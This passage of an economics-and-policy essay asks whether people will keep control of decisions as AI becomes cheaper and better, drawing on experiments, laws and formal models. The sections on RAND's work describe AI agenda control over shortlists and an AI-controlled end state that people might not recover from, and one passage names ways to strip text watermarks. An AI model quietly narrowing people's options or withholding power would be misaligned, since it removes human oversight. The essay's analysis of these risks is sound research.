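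The insurer's position resembles Case 2 as long as the software is only cheaper, because its rivals can't save more than the handlers cost. A company whose human decision-makers account for 3% of its costs might keep them indefinitely. The insurer is much worse off if the software also makes better decisions. A rival that predicts risks more accurately can offer the safest customers lower prices and leave the insurer with the expensive ones, and the resulting losses aren't limited to what the handlers cost.

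Kulveit and colleagues expect that AI will eventually make better and faster decisions about investments and supply chains too, which would put companies in Case 3. Like the food wholesaler, these companies could forgo only as much as their profit margins allow. If competition pushes prices down by 10% a year and a company's costs stay the same, a 5% margin lasts about six months.

No rival can drive a saver out of business for choosing her own funds, but her choices may leave other people worse off. *Choose Your Agent* points out that a person who refuses to delegate to an AI in a group negotiation can reduce her own gains and worsen the offers everyone else receives. The others would then have a reason to avoid her. For example, a landlord who gets quicker and better offers from tenants' AI agents might stop replying to people who negotiate for themselves.

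## How much people differ, and whether a committed minority is enough

In the three cases, buyers with the same premium all gave up human control at the same time. Real buyers would give it up one by one. If a few would pay ten times as much for a human, or would refuse a machine at any price, some human control could last for decades after the average buyer had given it up.

### Who pays for control and who doesn't

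In the quiz experiment, few of the 69 participants would pay close to the average premium. By the stricter count, about a quarter of them accounted for the entire premium, and most of the others wouldn't pay anything.

In the game about delegating a project, by contrast, 83% of principals valued control. The methods may explain much of the difference, since the stricter count in the quiz excluded small premiums and the count in the game included them. Neither figure is a reliable estimate of how many people care about control.

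What people want also depends on the decision. Judging by the healthcare survey, at least a third of American adults would refuse any AI in deciding insurance claims but accept it for translating what a patient says. Wheeler and colleagues cite research in which people's opinions of a particular use of AI were a better predictor of whether they intended to use AI than their general attitudes were. There may therefore be a different committed minority for each kind of decision, rather than a single one.

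In Wheeler and colleagues' survey, people wanted more automation if they trusted the AI agent, had already used AI for the task or expected to save money. They wanted less if they thought automation would make their lives less fulfilling. Privacy worries made no clear difference once the researchers accounted for the other factors. People who wanted AI to take the lead also wanted more automation, but those are nearly the same preference. The result about fulfillment is more interesting, because someone who enjoys planning her own trips has a reason to keep doing so even if an agent would plan them better.

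Evidence on age, income and culture is thinner. Wheeler and colleagues cite a smart-home study in which security worries deterred older and more educated consumers more than others. Those worries are beliefs about risk, so they might disappear if the devices became safer. Self-reliance was the main motive for wanting control in both France and Japan, though this doesn't show that people in the two countries would pay equally for control. Richer households favor labor-intensive goods, but wealthy investors were as open to automated portfolios as other investors. The rich may therefore want more human service without wanting more human control.

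Expertise could matter more than any of these. In one early experiment, experienced professionals relied on algorithms less than laypeople did. If that is also true of senior doctors and judges, the people most reluctant to hand decisions to algorithms may have some say in whether their hospitals and courts do so.

### What a median can hide

Suppose two populations both have a median premium of 100%, so half the people in each would pay at least twice the AI's price for a human. In the first, premiums follow an exponential distribution, so the number of people still willing to pay halves with every 100 percentage points added to the premium. In the second, one plus the premium follows a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1, so the number halves each time the human's price doubles relative to the AI's. Economists often use Pareto distributions to describe large fortunes, because a few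 people have far more wealth than the rest.

If r is the human price divided by the AI price, the share of people who still choose a human is:

exponential: 2^(−(r − 1))

Pareto: 1/r

| Human price divided by AI price | Still choose a human (exponential) | Still choose a human (Pareto) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 71% | 67% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 10% |
| 100 | Practically nobody | 1% |

The share of people choosing a human is almost the same in the two populations until the human costs more than twice as much as the AI. After that, it depends on the people with the largest premiums (the upper tail of the distribution). If the two prices start out equal and the ratio of the human's price to the AI's grows by 10% a year, as in Case 1, the share falls to 1% after about 20 years in the first population and 46 years in the second.

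In the Pareto population, when a human costs 100 times as much as a machine, the 1% of buyers who hold out for a human each pay 100 times what the others pay. Human providers then collect about half of all the money while making 1% of the decisions. This is another reason not to infer human control from human income, since a profession could earn as much as the machines that had replaced it for almost all decisions.

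The Pareto pattern can't continue forever, because nobody can pay more than she has. Many people could afford $100 for a human ruling on a pension if an AI ruling cost $1, but very few could pay $200,000 for a human surgeon if an AI operation cost $2,000. A small group of customers may also be too few to keep a human service open. If 10% of a bank branch's 5,000 customers insisted on a human loan officer, the officer would have 500 customers. If only 0.2% did, there would be ten, and the branch would probably let the officer go. Those ten would then lose the option, however much they valued it.

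Some people may not accept a machine's decision at any price. Someone who believes that only a person may punish another person won't change her mind because software has become cheaper. If 3% of people feel this way about a decision, at least 3% will refuse the machine however much more a human costs, as long as they can afford a human and somebody still offers one.

The experiments described so far can't show whether such a floor exists or how thick the upper tail is. In the computer game market, nobody could bid more than $1, so a customer who would have paid $1 made the same bid as one who would have paid $50. Readers of the story about the professor could offer at most 50 cents for its ending. In the quiz experiment, a participant could give up at most her partner's chance of winning $20. If a human costs ten or 100 times as much as the AI, only people above these limits would still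 choose the human, and the experiments can't distinguish among them.

Larger samples would help a little. If 1% of people would refuse at any price, a random group of 69 has a 50% chance of including none of them. But even with a huge sample, researchers can't learn what people would do at prices they weren't offered. Asking about enormous hypothetical prices doesn't solve this either, because people can say "never" without giving up any money.

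The quiz experiment suggests that few people value control very strongly, since participants almost always took the better bet once control became expensive. However, they were betting on trivia, which few people have moral convictions about.

### The Amish

The Amish, a Christian group in North America known for rejecting much modern technology, are a minority that has held out for generations, even though doing so takes real sacrifice. Each congregation, usually a few dozen families, has its own rules about which technologies to allow, and its members review them together. Many congregations forbid members to own cars but let them hire a driver, or keep telephones out of the house but allow a shared one in a hut at the end of the lane. They care less about how well a device works than about how it would affect family and community life.

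A rule that binds the whole congregation removes some of the pressure that pushed the food wholesaler to automate. If no farmer in the congregation may plow with a tractor, none can get ahead of the others by buying one. Such a rule also helps people whose own preference is weak to abstain. A young carpenter might like a smartphone and would probably buy one if it were only up to him, but he would risk his standing in the community. Baptized members who break serious rules and don't repent can face shunning. An experiment that measured his personal willingness to pay would badly underestimate how long he will go without a phone.

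The Amish have grown from a few thousand people in 1900 to around 400,000 now, because they have large families and most of their children choose to join the church as adults. So a group can give up a great deal of convenience and income and still grow faster than the population around it.

But the Amish are only about one in a thousand people in the United States and Canada, and they control little beyond their own farms, workshops and schools. They depend on the society around them, selling furniture to outsiders, using public roads and going to modern hospitals. They also depend on other people's tolerance. In 1972, for example, the US Supreme Court ruled that Wisconsin couldn't force Amish children to attend school after the eighth grade. A similar community could keep AI out of its own decisions while machines ran the economy around it, if it could still afford land and the government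 left it alone.

The Amish also have a shared faith and a community that can enforce its rules. People who want a human to decide their insurance claims have neither. They mostly don't know each other, and any of them can switch to a cheaper insurer without the others noticing.

### Preferences weighted by wealth

In a market, people's preferences count in proportion to how much money they have. If a billionaire who doesn't care whether humans run her bank has more to deposit than ten thousand people who do care, she matters more to the banking industry than they do. A committed minority therefore keeps its influence only if it keeps its share of wealth.

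Suppose people who insist on human control start with half of all capital, but their capital grows 2 percentage points a year more slowly than everyone else's because they pay for human managers or turn down better investments. After t years, their share is:

1/(1 + e^(0.02t))

Their share of capital falls to about 27% after 50 years, 12% after 100 and 2% after 200, even if none of them changes her mind or becomes poorer. If everyone else's capital grows at 7% a year and theirs at 5%, they become about 12 times as rich over the first 50 years but lose nearly half their influence. The gap in growth could widen as machines improve, which would speed up the decline.

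This selection works only against preferences that cost people capital. A woman who insists on a human doctor but lets an algorithm invest her savings falls behind only by what she pays the doctor. So wealthy people in the future might still care a great deal about having human doctors, teachers and judges. They would be much less likely to insist on making their own investment decisions, and those decisions determine what companies build and who runs them.

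In the Forethought essay, Trammell also argues against the idea that rivalry for status will sustain the demand for human work. He accepts that the rich will at first bid up the price of scarce things, including human labor. But they can also compete by owning something impressive and productive or, in the purest form of the contest, by being the richest. People already sacrifice some returns to own sports teams, racehorses and famous restaurants, and he suspects status was part of why Elon Musk founded the rocket company SpaceX and Jeff Bezos founded its rival Blue Origin.

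Someone who spends her fortune on servants and private concerts has less left to invest. Trammell therefore expects wealth to concentrate among people who would rather compete by investing. He thinks that once machines can build machines without human labor, two people each trying to own more capital than the other could in principle be enough to push labor's share of income to zero.

It's less clear whether such people would keep control. Somebody who buys a newspaper for status may want to run it herself, even if software would run it better. But if she is competing over the size of her fortune, she falls behind each time she makes a decision that a machine would make better, and a rival who delegates will overtake her.

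Both arguments assume that fortunes stay with people who have the same preferences. A daughter who inherits a fortune built by algorithms may spend it on musicians, or give it to a charity that employs human caseworkers. Taxes could break up large fortunes faster than differences in growth build them. The 2-point gap is only an illustration, since nobody has measured how much capital people lose by insisting on human control.

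### Rules that voters can make

Each person has one vote, however much they own. In the example above, the people who want human control might own only 27% of the capital after 50 years but still be half the electorate. A weak preference that most people share can therefore have more effect through law than through purchases.

Suppose every worker in a state would give up $10 a year for a guarantee that a person will review any decision to fire them, and the reviews would cost employers $6 per worker. Workers and employers could both gain from the guarantee. But few people would turn down a job over $10, and an employer that advertised the guarantee might attract the applicants most worried about being fired. Employers may therefore never offer it, but a law can provide it to everyone at once.

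Since 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's main data-protection law, has given people the right not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on them. There are exceptions, such as when the person consents or a contract requires the decision, but even then they can give their side, contest the result and ask for a human to step in. This is very close to what the man with the pension request wants, and he could get it without having to outbid a machine.

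Governments can also take such rights away. The European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 in a package to simplify the EU's digital rules. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, warned that automated decisions could become the default in employment and credit, and human intervention little more than a formality. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that an early compromise text from the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, appeared to drop the changes. The Council agreed its position on the package in October 2026. According to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, negotiations will begin once the European Parliament has agreed its own. One argument for the package was that the existing rules are too burdensome, and that argument will get stronger if keeping humans involved continues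 to get more expensive relative to AI.

California passed a narrower rule in September 2026. Senate Bill 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act," bars employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or fire workers. According to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, from July 2027 an employer that relies primarily on such a system must have a person corroborate the decision, using the information behind the system's output or other evidence such as personnel records and witness interviews. If the reviewer can't corroborate the decision or finds the output misleading, the employer can't use the output. The employer must also tell the worker that it relied on the system and whom to contact about it.

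This law passed on the second attempt and covers much less than the first bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2025. HR Dive reports that he objected to its notification requirements, which would have applied to businesses using "even the most innocuous tools." The vetoed bill would also have covered hiring, promotion and independent contractors.

Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports that the California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored the new bill and that the state's Chamber of Commerce opposed it because of compliance costs and possible penalties. Even if everyone's vote counts equally, businesses with a lot to lose will lobby hard, while a worker who values human review at $10 a year is unlikely to spend an afternoon writing to her senator. A committed minority can matter most here. It may be too small to keep human services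 going through its own purchases, but it can organize a campaign for a rule that most people mildly favor.

California went further in healthcare that day with another new law, which bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgment, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*.

How much control the firing law preserves will depend on how employers carry it out. Suppose a warehouse has 1,000 workers, and its software recommends firing 20 of them for low productivity. A manager reads those 20 files, finds late arrivals or missed targets in each, and approves all 20 dismissals. She could have stopped any of them and may have read every page carefully. But she never opened the other 980 files, some of which might have looked just as bad, so the software still determined whose jobs were at risk.

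## Automation that buyers cannot see

The workers fired from that warehouse could see that a manager had signed their dismissals, but not how the software had selected their files. Customers often know even less about what they buy. Someone willing to pay for human decisions can act on that preference only if she can tell whether a person or software made them.

A couple might book their honeymoon through a travel agent because they want a person to plan it. The agent talks to them for an hour and recommends a hotel in Crete. An AI system has already chosen the hotels the agency works with and set the agency's prices. During the meeting, it also narrows 900 hotels to three and drafts the itinerary that the agent prints out. The couple go home pleased, believing that no machine was involved.

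Planning a trip has five stages: choosing suppliers, setting prices, narrowing the options, drafting the advice and serving the customer. Suppose each stage adds a fifth of the value, and customers see only the last one. Even if every customer insists on a human, this keeps humans in control of work that adds at most 20% of the value, and less if the travel agent only passes on what the software suggests.

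Spending can make this automation hard to notice. If AI cuts the cost of each of the four hidden stages from $20 to $1 while the agent's stage still costs $20, human work makes up 83% of the cost but only one stage in five. Even one in five probably overstates the agent's influence, because discarding 897 hotels may shape the honeymoon more than anything she says about the remaining three.

Companies have good reason to automate the stages buyers cannot see first, since this saves money and no customer complains. *The Role of AI in Online Reviews* (2026) describes a similar incentive for businesses to mass-produce reviews with AI without disclosing it. Readers without special expertise often can't tell such text from human writing.

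### When any seller can claim to be human

The agency could advertise that people plan every part of its trips. But if customers can't check, a rival that automates everything can advertise the same thing.

Suppose buyers would pay 40% more for human-made goods but think only half the sellers who claim to make them are telling the truth. They will then offer about 20% more. If human production costs 30% more, honest sellers lose money and leave the market, while dishonest sellers collect the extra 20% without the extra costs. For honest sellers to stay, buyers would have to think at least 75% of the claims are true, since 75% of 40% is 30%.

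The example assumes that the goods are otherwise identical, that buyers trust every claim equally and that they never find out the truth. Its most doubtful assumption is that value is proportional to belief, so that someone who is half sure pays half the premium. An art collector might pay nothing extra without proof, while a tourist who enjoys the story on the label might pay nearly the full 40%.

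Once the honest sellers leave, all the remaining claims are false, and buyers who realize this stop paying any premium. The economist George Akerlof described this problem in 1970 using the market for used cars. Buyers can't recognize a good car, so they offer too little, and owners of good cars withdraw them. In most experiments on what people pay for human-made things, buyers could trust the researchers to tell them who made what, so real sellers may not be able to collect the premiums that those experiments find.

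Books may be an early case. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) found that revenue per book fell as AI titles filled the catalog, even among books with no detected AI text. The pattern reversed in fantasy, supernatural and horror, the genre that AI reached latest and least, so a general slump in the market probably doesn't explain the drop. Books with and without AI text compete for the same rankings and recommendations, and readers don't know which is which. Since September 2023, Amazon has required people who publish through its Kindle service to disclose AI-generated content to the company, but readers don't see those disclosures (*Is This Book AI-Generated?*, 2026). The market study attributes the lost revenue to the number of AI titles, whatever their quality, so it doesn't show how many readers would have paid more to avoid them.

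### A manager who approves what AI prepares

Inside a company, even the person in charge may not see how the software reached its proposals. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, show how someone can keep formal authority, the right to decide, while real authority passes to whoever is better informed. In their model, a boss has the right to choose a project, and a subordinate looks into the possibilities and proposes one. The boss can also investigate. If she learns enough, she picks her own favorite. If she doesn't, she approves the subordinate's proposal, because choosing blindly could turn out much worse. Before subtracting the cost of her effort, she can expect to gain:

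EB + (1 − E)eαB

E is the probability that she becomes informed, and e is the probability that the subordinate does. B is what her favorite project is worth to her, and α is the fraction of B she can expect from the subordinate's favorite.

The subordinate could also be an AI system. Suppose a manager at a food company approves suppliers that an AI proposes. The best supplier would save $1,000 on an order, and the AI's choice saves $800 on average, so α is 0.8. If the AI always has a proposal ready, e is 1. Investigating an order thoroughly would gain the manager another $200 on average, so if it takes $300 worth of her time, she does better to approve the proposal unread. If the AI improves until its choices save $980 on average, investigating would gain her only $20.

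So a manager can lose real authority without being lazy or giving up any rights. She could overrule the AI at any time, but the better its decisions suit her, the less reason she has to learn enough to do so. Aghion and Tirole show that overload and urgency have a similar effect, and a manager whose company has automated everything around her is likely to face both.

In the model, human subordinates put less effort into their proposals when the boss often overrules them, so the boss sometimes gains by giving them the right to decide. An AI system doesn't lose motivation when somebody overrules it, so companies have less reason to transfer formal authority to it. People may therefore keep the right to decide long after they have stopped exercising it.

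Some of the authority over a decision may belong to the company that built the AI. Vendors train their models to follow values such as honesty and avoiding harm, and *Behavioural feasible set* tested how this affects business advice. The study gave models 20 decisions with two options each, then described circumstances that could justify switching from one option to the other. A version of Meta's Llama with this training was much less able to switch than a version without it, and leading commercial models were about as rigid or more so. Some rigidity is desirable, since the same training stops a model from recommending something dangerous. But it may also keep a manager from seeing an option she would have chosen, however often she rewrites her instructions.

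### Counting votes and writing shortlists

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), an April report from the research organization RAND, uses the mathematics of group decisions to describe how people could lose control of important choices they make together. The model is built on decisive coalitions, which are groups whose members can settle a choice if they agree. A decisive coalition is minimal if it needs every one of its members to do this. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

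Suppose five doctors on a hospital committee choose equipment by majority vote. Any three of them form a minimal coalition, and there are ten ways to pick three doctors from five. Moon and Boudreaux identify three ways AI could reduce human control:

- **Human disenfranchisement:** fewer people take part, for example because the hospital automates part of the committee's work and keeps only three doctors.
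- **AI enfranchisement:** AI systems gain decision-making power, for example by taking over two of the five seats.
- **AI agenda control:** AI shapes which options reach the people who decide, for example by cutting 60 scanners down to three before the doctors vote.

| Who votes | Size of a minimal coalition | Number of minimal coalitions | Number with only doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five doctors | 3 | 10 | 10 |
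| Three doctors | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Three doctors and two AI systems | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Five doctors, from an AI's shortlist | 3 | 10 | 10 |

The table counts only the final vote, so it misses agenda control. The doctors have all the votes, but they can't choose a scanner they have never heard of. To notice the change, we would have to count the shortlist as a separate decision, which the AI makes alone. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls this mechanism the most subtle of the three, because people don't know about the options the AI has excluded.

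The model also has an end state, in which a single minimal coalition decides everything. That coalition could be a human dictator, so it matters who is in the coalition as well as how many coalitions remain. Boudreaux warns that people might not recover from an end state controlled by AI. The AI systems would have to agree to give power back, and, as at the food wholesaler, people might no longer know how to manage without them. The model shows mathematically how control could disappear, but it provides no evidence of how fast this is happening.

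Boudreaux suggests watching how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decisions the AI handles. Override rates are easy to collect but hard to interpret. Suppose the food company's manager would disagree with 20% of the AI's proposals if she investigated them, but she investigates only half, so she overrides 10%. If the rate later falls to 1%, the AI may have improved so much that she would disagree with only 2% of its proposals, or it may be no better and she now investigates only one in 20. The company could find out which by occasionally inserting a bad proposal and seeing whether she catches it.

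Moon and Boudreaux also recommend considering a minimum human presence in high-stakes decisions. This would stop a hospital from replacing doctors on the committee with AI systems, but five doctors voting on an AI's shortlist would already comply. The doctors would also need some way to examine the scanners that the AI left out.

### What the new European rules reveal

Governments can make companies disclose automation that customers can't see, as the European Union's AI Act now does for some uses of AI. According to Loyens & Loeff's *AI Act Transparency Obligations* (2026), most of these disclosure duties began on August 2, 2026, and a grace period for generative AI systems already on the market ended on December 2. Providers must mark the text, images, audio and video their systems generate so that software can recognize them as AI-made. Companies that publish deepfakes must disclose that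 the content is artificial. Dagens PS's *2 december* (2026) adds that chatbots must make clear that they are machines, and that fines for breaking the marking rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

Infostart's *Mostantól vízjelezni kell az AI által készített képeket, videókat, szövegeket* (2026) describes several forms the marks take. Providers can attach a signed record of a picture's origin to the file. They can also change the pixels in ways that people can't see but software can still detect after someone crops or compresses the picture. For text, a secret key makes the model slightly favor certain words, and a detector with the key looks for the resulting pattern. Rewording the text, translating it into English and back, or running it through a model on one's own computer can destroy this pattern.

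People can't see these marks without the right software. The marks identify AI content, so their absence doesn't prove that a person made something. A seller who wants to pass off AI work as human has a strong incentive to remove them.

Publishers must also visibly label AI-generated text on matters of public interest unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility. If a glance counted as review, a news site could publish thousands of AI articles a day without labels. The law firm Greenberg Traurig reads the European Commission's draft guidelines as requiring substantive editorial oversight, so a person merely checking the text wouldn't qualify. To enforce that, an inspector would still have to establish how carefully somebody had read an article.

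Enforcement may be uneven. Dagens PS reports that Sweden's telecoms regulator has a mandate to check the marks only until the end of 2026. The government is merging it into a new agency whose instructions don't mention supervising the AI Act.

The bigger gap is that these duties mostly concern content and conversations. The travel agency doesn't have to tell the couple that AI chose its hotels, and a price can't carry a hidden mark the way an image or text can. The Act's rules for high-risk systems go further and will require companies to tell people when such a system helps make decisions about them, for example in hiring or lending. But lawmakers have postponed those rules to December 2027 for most such uses, according to William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026). Even then, an applicant may learn that her bank used AI but not how much it contributed to the decision.

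### Paying a machine to spot a machine

Buyers who don't trust labels could try to detect AI work themselves, but people are bad at this. *Paying AI to Detect AI* (Fu and Hanaki, 2025) cites a review of 56 papers in which people correctly distinguished real from AI-generated material 55.5% of the time, and 52% for text, when guessing would be right about half the time. Software has scored above 90% in some tests, but in an assessment of 14 tools, they often did only slightly better than chance on AI text, and paraphrasing could fool them.

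In January 2025, Fu and Hanaki tested how much 158 students in Japan would pay for help estimating what percentage of a news article an AI had written. The students read each of 22 short articles for 30 seconds, gave an estimate, then had two more minutes to revise it. Before each half of the experiment, they bid up to 500 yen per article for help with the revision. Some could bid to use a detector based on ChatGPT, and others to chat with another student.

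Students bid about twice as much to use the detector as to talk to another student. When the model GPT-4o had written the AI passages, their opening bids averaged 207 yen for the detector and 110 yen for talking to another student. After seeing how they had done in the first half, they bid 244 and 92 yen. But the detector didn't improve their accuracy any more than talking to another student did. With GPT-4o's articles, students would have done better by answering 50% every time. The researchers used the bids to estimate that, on these articles, students earned about 310 yen less when they used the detector than when they worked alone, and 156 yen less when they talked to another student.

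The detector was a general chatbot with special instructions, so a purpose-built tool might have done better. Estimating a percentage is also harder than saying whether AI was involved. Still, the results resemble those for stock forecasts, where people also overpaid for an algorithm's advice. A buyer who wants to avoid AI could easily pay for a tool and be wrongly reassured by its results.

However, a good detector could keep honest sellers in the market with the 40% premium. Suppose half the sellers are honest, and a tool clears 95% of honest sellers and 20% of dishonest ones. About 83% of cleared sellers are honest, so buyers offer them 33% more, which covers the 30% extra cost of human production. If the tool clears 40% of dishonest sellers instead, only 70% of cleared sellers are honest, and honest sellers leave because the 28% more that buyers offer doesn't cover that cost.

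*When Life Gives You AI* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about another hidden attribute, the quality of AI systems. In a simulated market where users couldn't tell good systems from bad ones, it found that even a simple badge could reduce harmful choices if the badge reliably identified the bad systems.

### Lessons from organic food and fair trade

Organic and fair-trade products have sold at higher prices for decades, even though shoppers can't see whether a farmer used synthetic pesticides or how much a trader paid for coffee beans. In 2015, Jens Hainmueller, Michael Hiscox and Sandra Sequeira reported an experiment in American grocery stores. Sales of two popular coffees rose by almost 10% when they carried a fair-trade label instead of a generic one. Sales of the more expensive coffee held steady when the stores raised its price by 8%, but sales of the cheaper one fell by 30% when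 its price rose by 9%.

Some coffee drinkers will pay more to change how traders treat growers they never meet. This is the best reply to the claim that buyers care only about the parts of a business they deal with directly. People might similarly pay for human decisions about a company's suppliers or prices if they trusted a label saying that humans made them. Organic food is a weaker precedent, because many people buy it for their own health. It also makes up only around 6% of American food sales, so most of the market can stay unchanged even when some buyers keep paying more.

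Organic labels are backed by inspections as well as the seller's word. Inspectors visit certified farms every year, examine their records and can test crops for pesticides. They can also compare a farm's sales with what its land could produce. These checks don't prevent all fraud. In 2019, an American court sentenced a Missouri farmer, Randy Constant, to ten years in prison over a scheme that sold more than $100 million worth of ordinary grain as organic. The organic market survived, which suggests that a label can remain useful despite some fraud as long as buyers believe most of the claims.

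Human-made labels are harder to check because using AI leaves little evidence. In the United States, the Authors Guild offers writers a "Human Authored" mark for their books, but it relies mainly on the writers' own declarations. Inspectors could ask for drafts or watch people work, but that costs money. If certification convinced buyers that 95% of certified claims were true, they would offer 38% more in the earlier example. An honest seller could then afford an audit that added 5% to her costs, but not one that added 10%. Small producers would find audits hardest to afford, because an inspector's visit costs about the same however little they sell.

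Auditing decisions means examining what the AI discarded as well as what people approved. At the warehouse, an auditor could pick 50 of the 980 unopened files at random and ask a manager to judge them without seeing the software's scores. At the travel agency, the auditor could ask an experienced agent to choose from all 900 hotels and check how often the agent's choices had been on the shortlist.

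The auditor could also compare decisions with working hours, as the inspectors compare sales with land. Suppose an insurer certifies that people decide all its claims, but three reviewers, each working 40 hours a week, approve 30,000 claims a week. They have about 14 seconds per claim, so the certificate can't mean much. If they had 20 minutes per claim, the auditor would know that they had time to decide each one, but not whether they did.

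## Whether the preference fades with use and between generations

An auditor can check whether people have time to decide an insurer's claims, but can't predict whether customers will still care about human control in twenty years. Delegation models usually assume that preferences stay fixed, as did the three cases of rising costs. If people care less about human control as machines spread, they could hand over decisions sooner than those cases suggest, including decisions they could easily afford to keep.

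People might get used to machines and stop fearing them. They might also get worse at decisions they no longer practice making, and so gain less by keeping control of them. People who grow up with AI may see delegation as normal and never feel that they gave anything up.

### Getting used to machines

Fifty safe rides in a driverless car should reassure a passenger who fears a crash, but they give someone who enjoys driving no reason to enjoy it less.

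Most experiments with algorithms last no more than an hour or so, which is too short to test whether the preference fades with use. In a longer experiment, published by Chacon, Kausel and Reyes in 2022, 401 people made financial predictions over 18 days with advice from a human or an algorithm. When the advice was poor, people relied on the algorithm less than on the human. Their reliance on the algorithm fell sharply in the first days and then leveled off without recovering.

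Shorter experiments from 2025 had mixed results. Participants in the pricing game by Normann and colleagues became less willing to adopt the algorithm over time, while the students who paid for an AI detector bid more for it after using it, although it hadn't helped them. At Vanguard, a good human adviser mattered almost as much to experienced clients as to clients in general, even though the clients who most disliked the automated service had probably left by then.

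In a survey by Wheeler and colleagues, people who had already used AI for a task wanted more of that task automated, by about 0.16 points on a scale from 0 to 4. This may reflect habituation, but people who like delegating are also more likely to have tried it. Suppose 50 people like handing a task to AI and 50 don't, and that 40 of the first group and 10 of the second have tried it. Then 80% of those with experience would like delegating, compared with 20% of those without, even if trying it changed nobody's mind.

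The survey could also understate habituation. Using AI may make people want more automation by building their trust in it, and the researchers adjusted for how much people trusted the AI agent, which would hide that part of the effect. Researchers could test for habituation by giving an AI agent to a random half of a group for several months and measuring everyone's control premium before and after. Nobody seems to have published such a test.

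### Losing the skill to decide

A person who hands over a decision also stops practicing it. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning Under AI Delegation*, a paper from March, model how skill and delegation change together. Here θ is again a person's skill and θa the AI's, while p is the share of tasks she delegates. Her skill and delegation change at these rates:

skill: θ(1 − θ)[(1 − p)(1 − θ) − Δpθ]

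delegation: κp(1 − p)[(1 − θ)² − (1 − θa)²]

In the first line, she learns from the tasks she does herself and forgets when she delegates, and Δ sets how quickly she forgets. In the second, she compares her own loss with the AI's and delegates more if the AI does better. How quickly she adjusts depends on κ.

Suppose two junior doctors read scans with a skill of 0.4, while the AI's skill is 0.5 and Δ is 2. The first doctor starts by delegating 10% of her scans. Her bracket starts at 0.54 − 0.08, which is positive, so she improves. She soon overtakes the AI and delegates less and less. The second doctor starts by delegating 60%. Her bracket starts at 0.24 − 0.48, which is negative, so she gets worse. This makes the AI look better, and she delegates even more. The first doctor ends up with full skill and no delegation, and the second with no skill and full delegation. Both states are stable,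 so a small change won't move either doctor out of hers.

Beginners are most at risk of ending up in the low-skill state. With the same AI and κ set to 3, someone whose skill is 0.2 ends up there if she starts by delegating more than about 7% of her work. A better AI lowers that threshold for everyone. It also makes the early gains from delegating last longer, so people may take years to notice that they are losing skill.

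In this model, people who overestimate the AI are also more likely to fall into the low-skill state, while people who react more strongly to its failures than to its successes are less likely to. A little algorithm aversion, which researchers usually treat as an error, therefore protects people's skills.

The model covers skill but leaves out any enjoyment of deciding, so delegation depends only on who performs better. But losing skill can look just like losing interest. The saver who values choosing her own funds at $100 a year keeps choosing while an algorithm would earn her only $60 more. Suppose she has a baby and lets the algorithm take over for two years. When she returns she is out of practice, and the algorithm would now earn her $150 more. She gives up choosing, although she values it as much as before. The model also leaves out the possibility that she enjoys choosing less because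 she is worse at it.

There is some evidence that skills do decline. Huang and Vishnoi cite a field experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues with high-school mathematics students in Turkey. Students who could use a plain chatbot did 48% better than other students on practice problems, but 17% worse on a later exam without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) cites a study of experienced doctors at four Polish clinics. The doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4% of those they did without AI afterwards. The study wasn't randomized, so differences between patients could explain some of the drop.

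Huang and Vishnoi acknowledge that their model omits people who check and correct the AI's work, and doing so might keep those people in practice. They also treat skill as a single number, although AI could sharpen some skills while eroding others. Their claim that delegation eventually worsens results depends on the assumption that people become perfect if they practice for long enough. If the AI would outperform even a lifelong expert, delegating wouldn't worsen results, but people would still lose the ability to take over.

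### Growing up with AI

Someone who has always chosen her own investments may feel she is losing something if an algorithm takes over. Her daughter, whose savings an algorithm has managed since birth, would have to ask for a right she never had. People often value things they own more than identical things they could buy, so the daughter might care less about control even if she resembles her mother in every other way.

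To tell whether generations really differ, researchers have to separate three kinds of change:

- An **age effect** occurs as people get older. A woman might want a human doctor more at 70 than she did at 25.
- A **period effect** touches everyone at about the same time, as a widely reported accident might.
- A **cohort effect** is a lasting difference between people born at different times, such as those who had AI tutors at school and those who didn't.

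A single survey can't separate the effects of age and birth cohort, because everyone who is 25 in it was born at about the same time. Repeated surveys help, but age always equals survey year minus birth year, so researchers still have to assume something about the effect of one of the three to estimate the effects of the other two.

Pew Research Center has asked Americans since 2021 whether AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited. Concern has risen among both younger and older people, which looks like a period effect. Most of the rise among people aged 30 and over came in the first two years. Concern is still rising among those under 30 and reached 55% in June 2026, a majority for the first time. The under-30 group has also changed, since adults aged 18 to 22 in 2026 were too young for the 2021 survey.

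Other polls don't show that young people are more relaxed about AI. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports that nearly half of adults under 30 think AI does more harm than good, compared with nearly four in ten adults overall. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that people under 30 are more concerned than those over 60. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes a September poll in which views weren't closely related to age.

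These results also show that a single survey can mislead. In May, CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) reported that younger people were somewhat less likely to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, and suggested that this may be because they are more familiar with it. But in Pew's June survey, adults under 30 were as likely to expect fewer jobs as people aged 30 to 64. The share of adults under 30 who expected this had also risen from 61% in 2024 to 73%, although they had surely become more familiar with AI in those two years.

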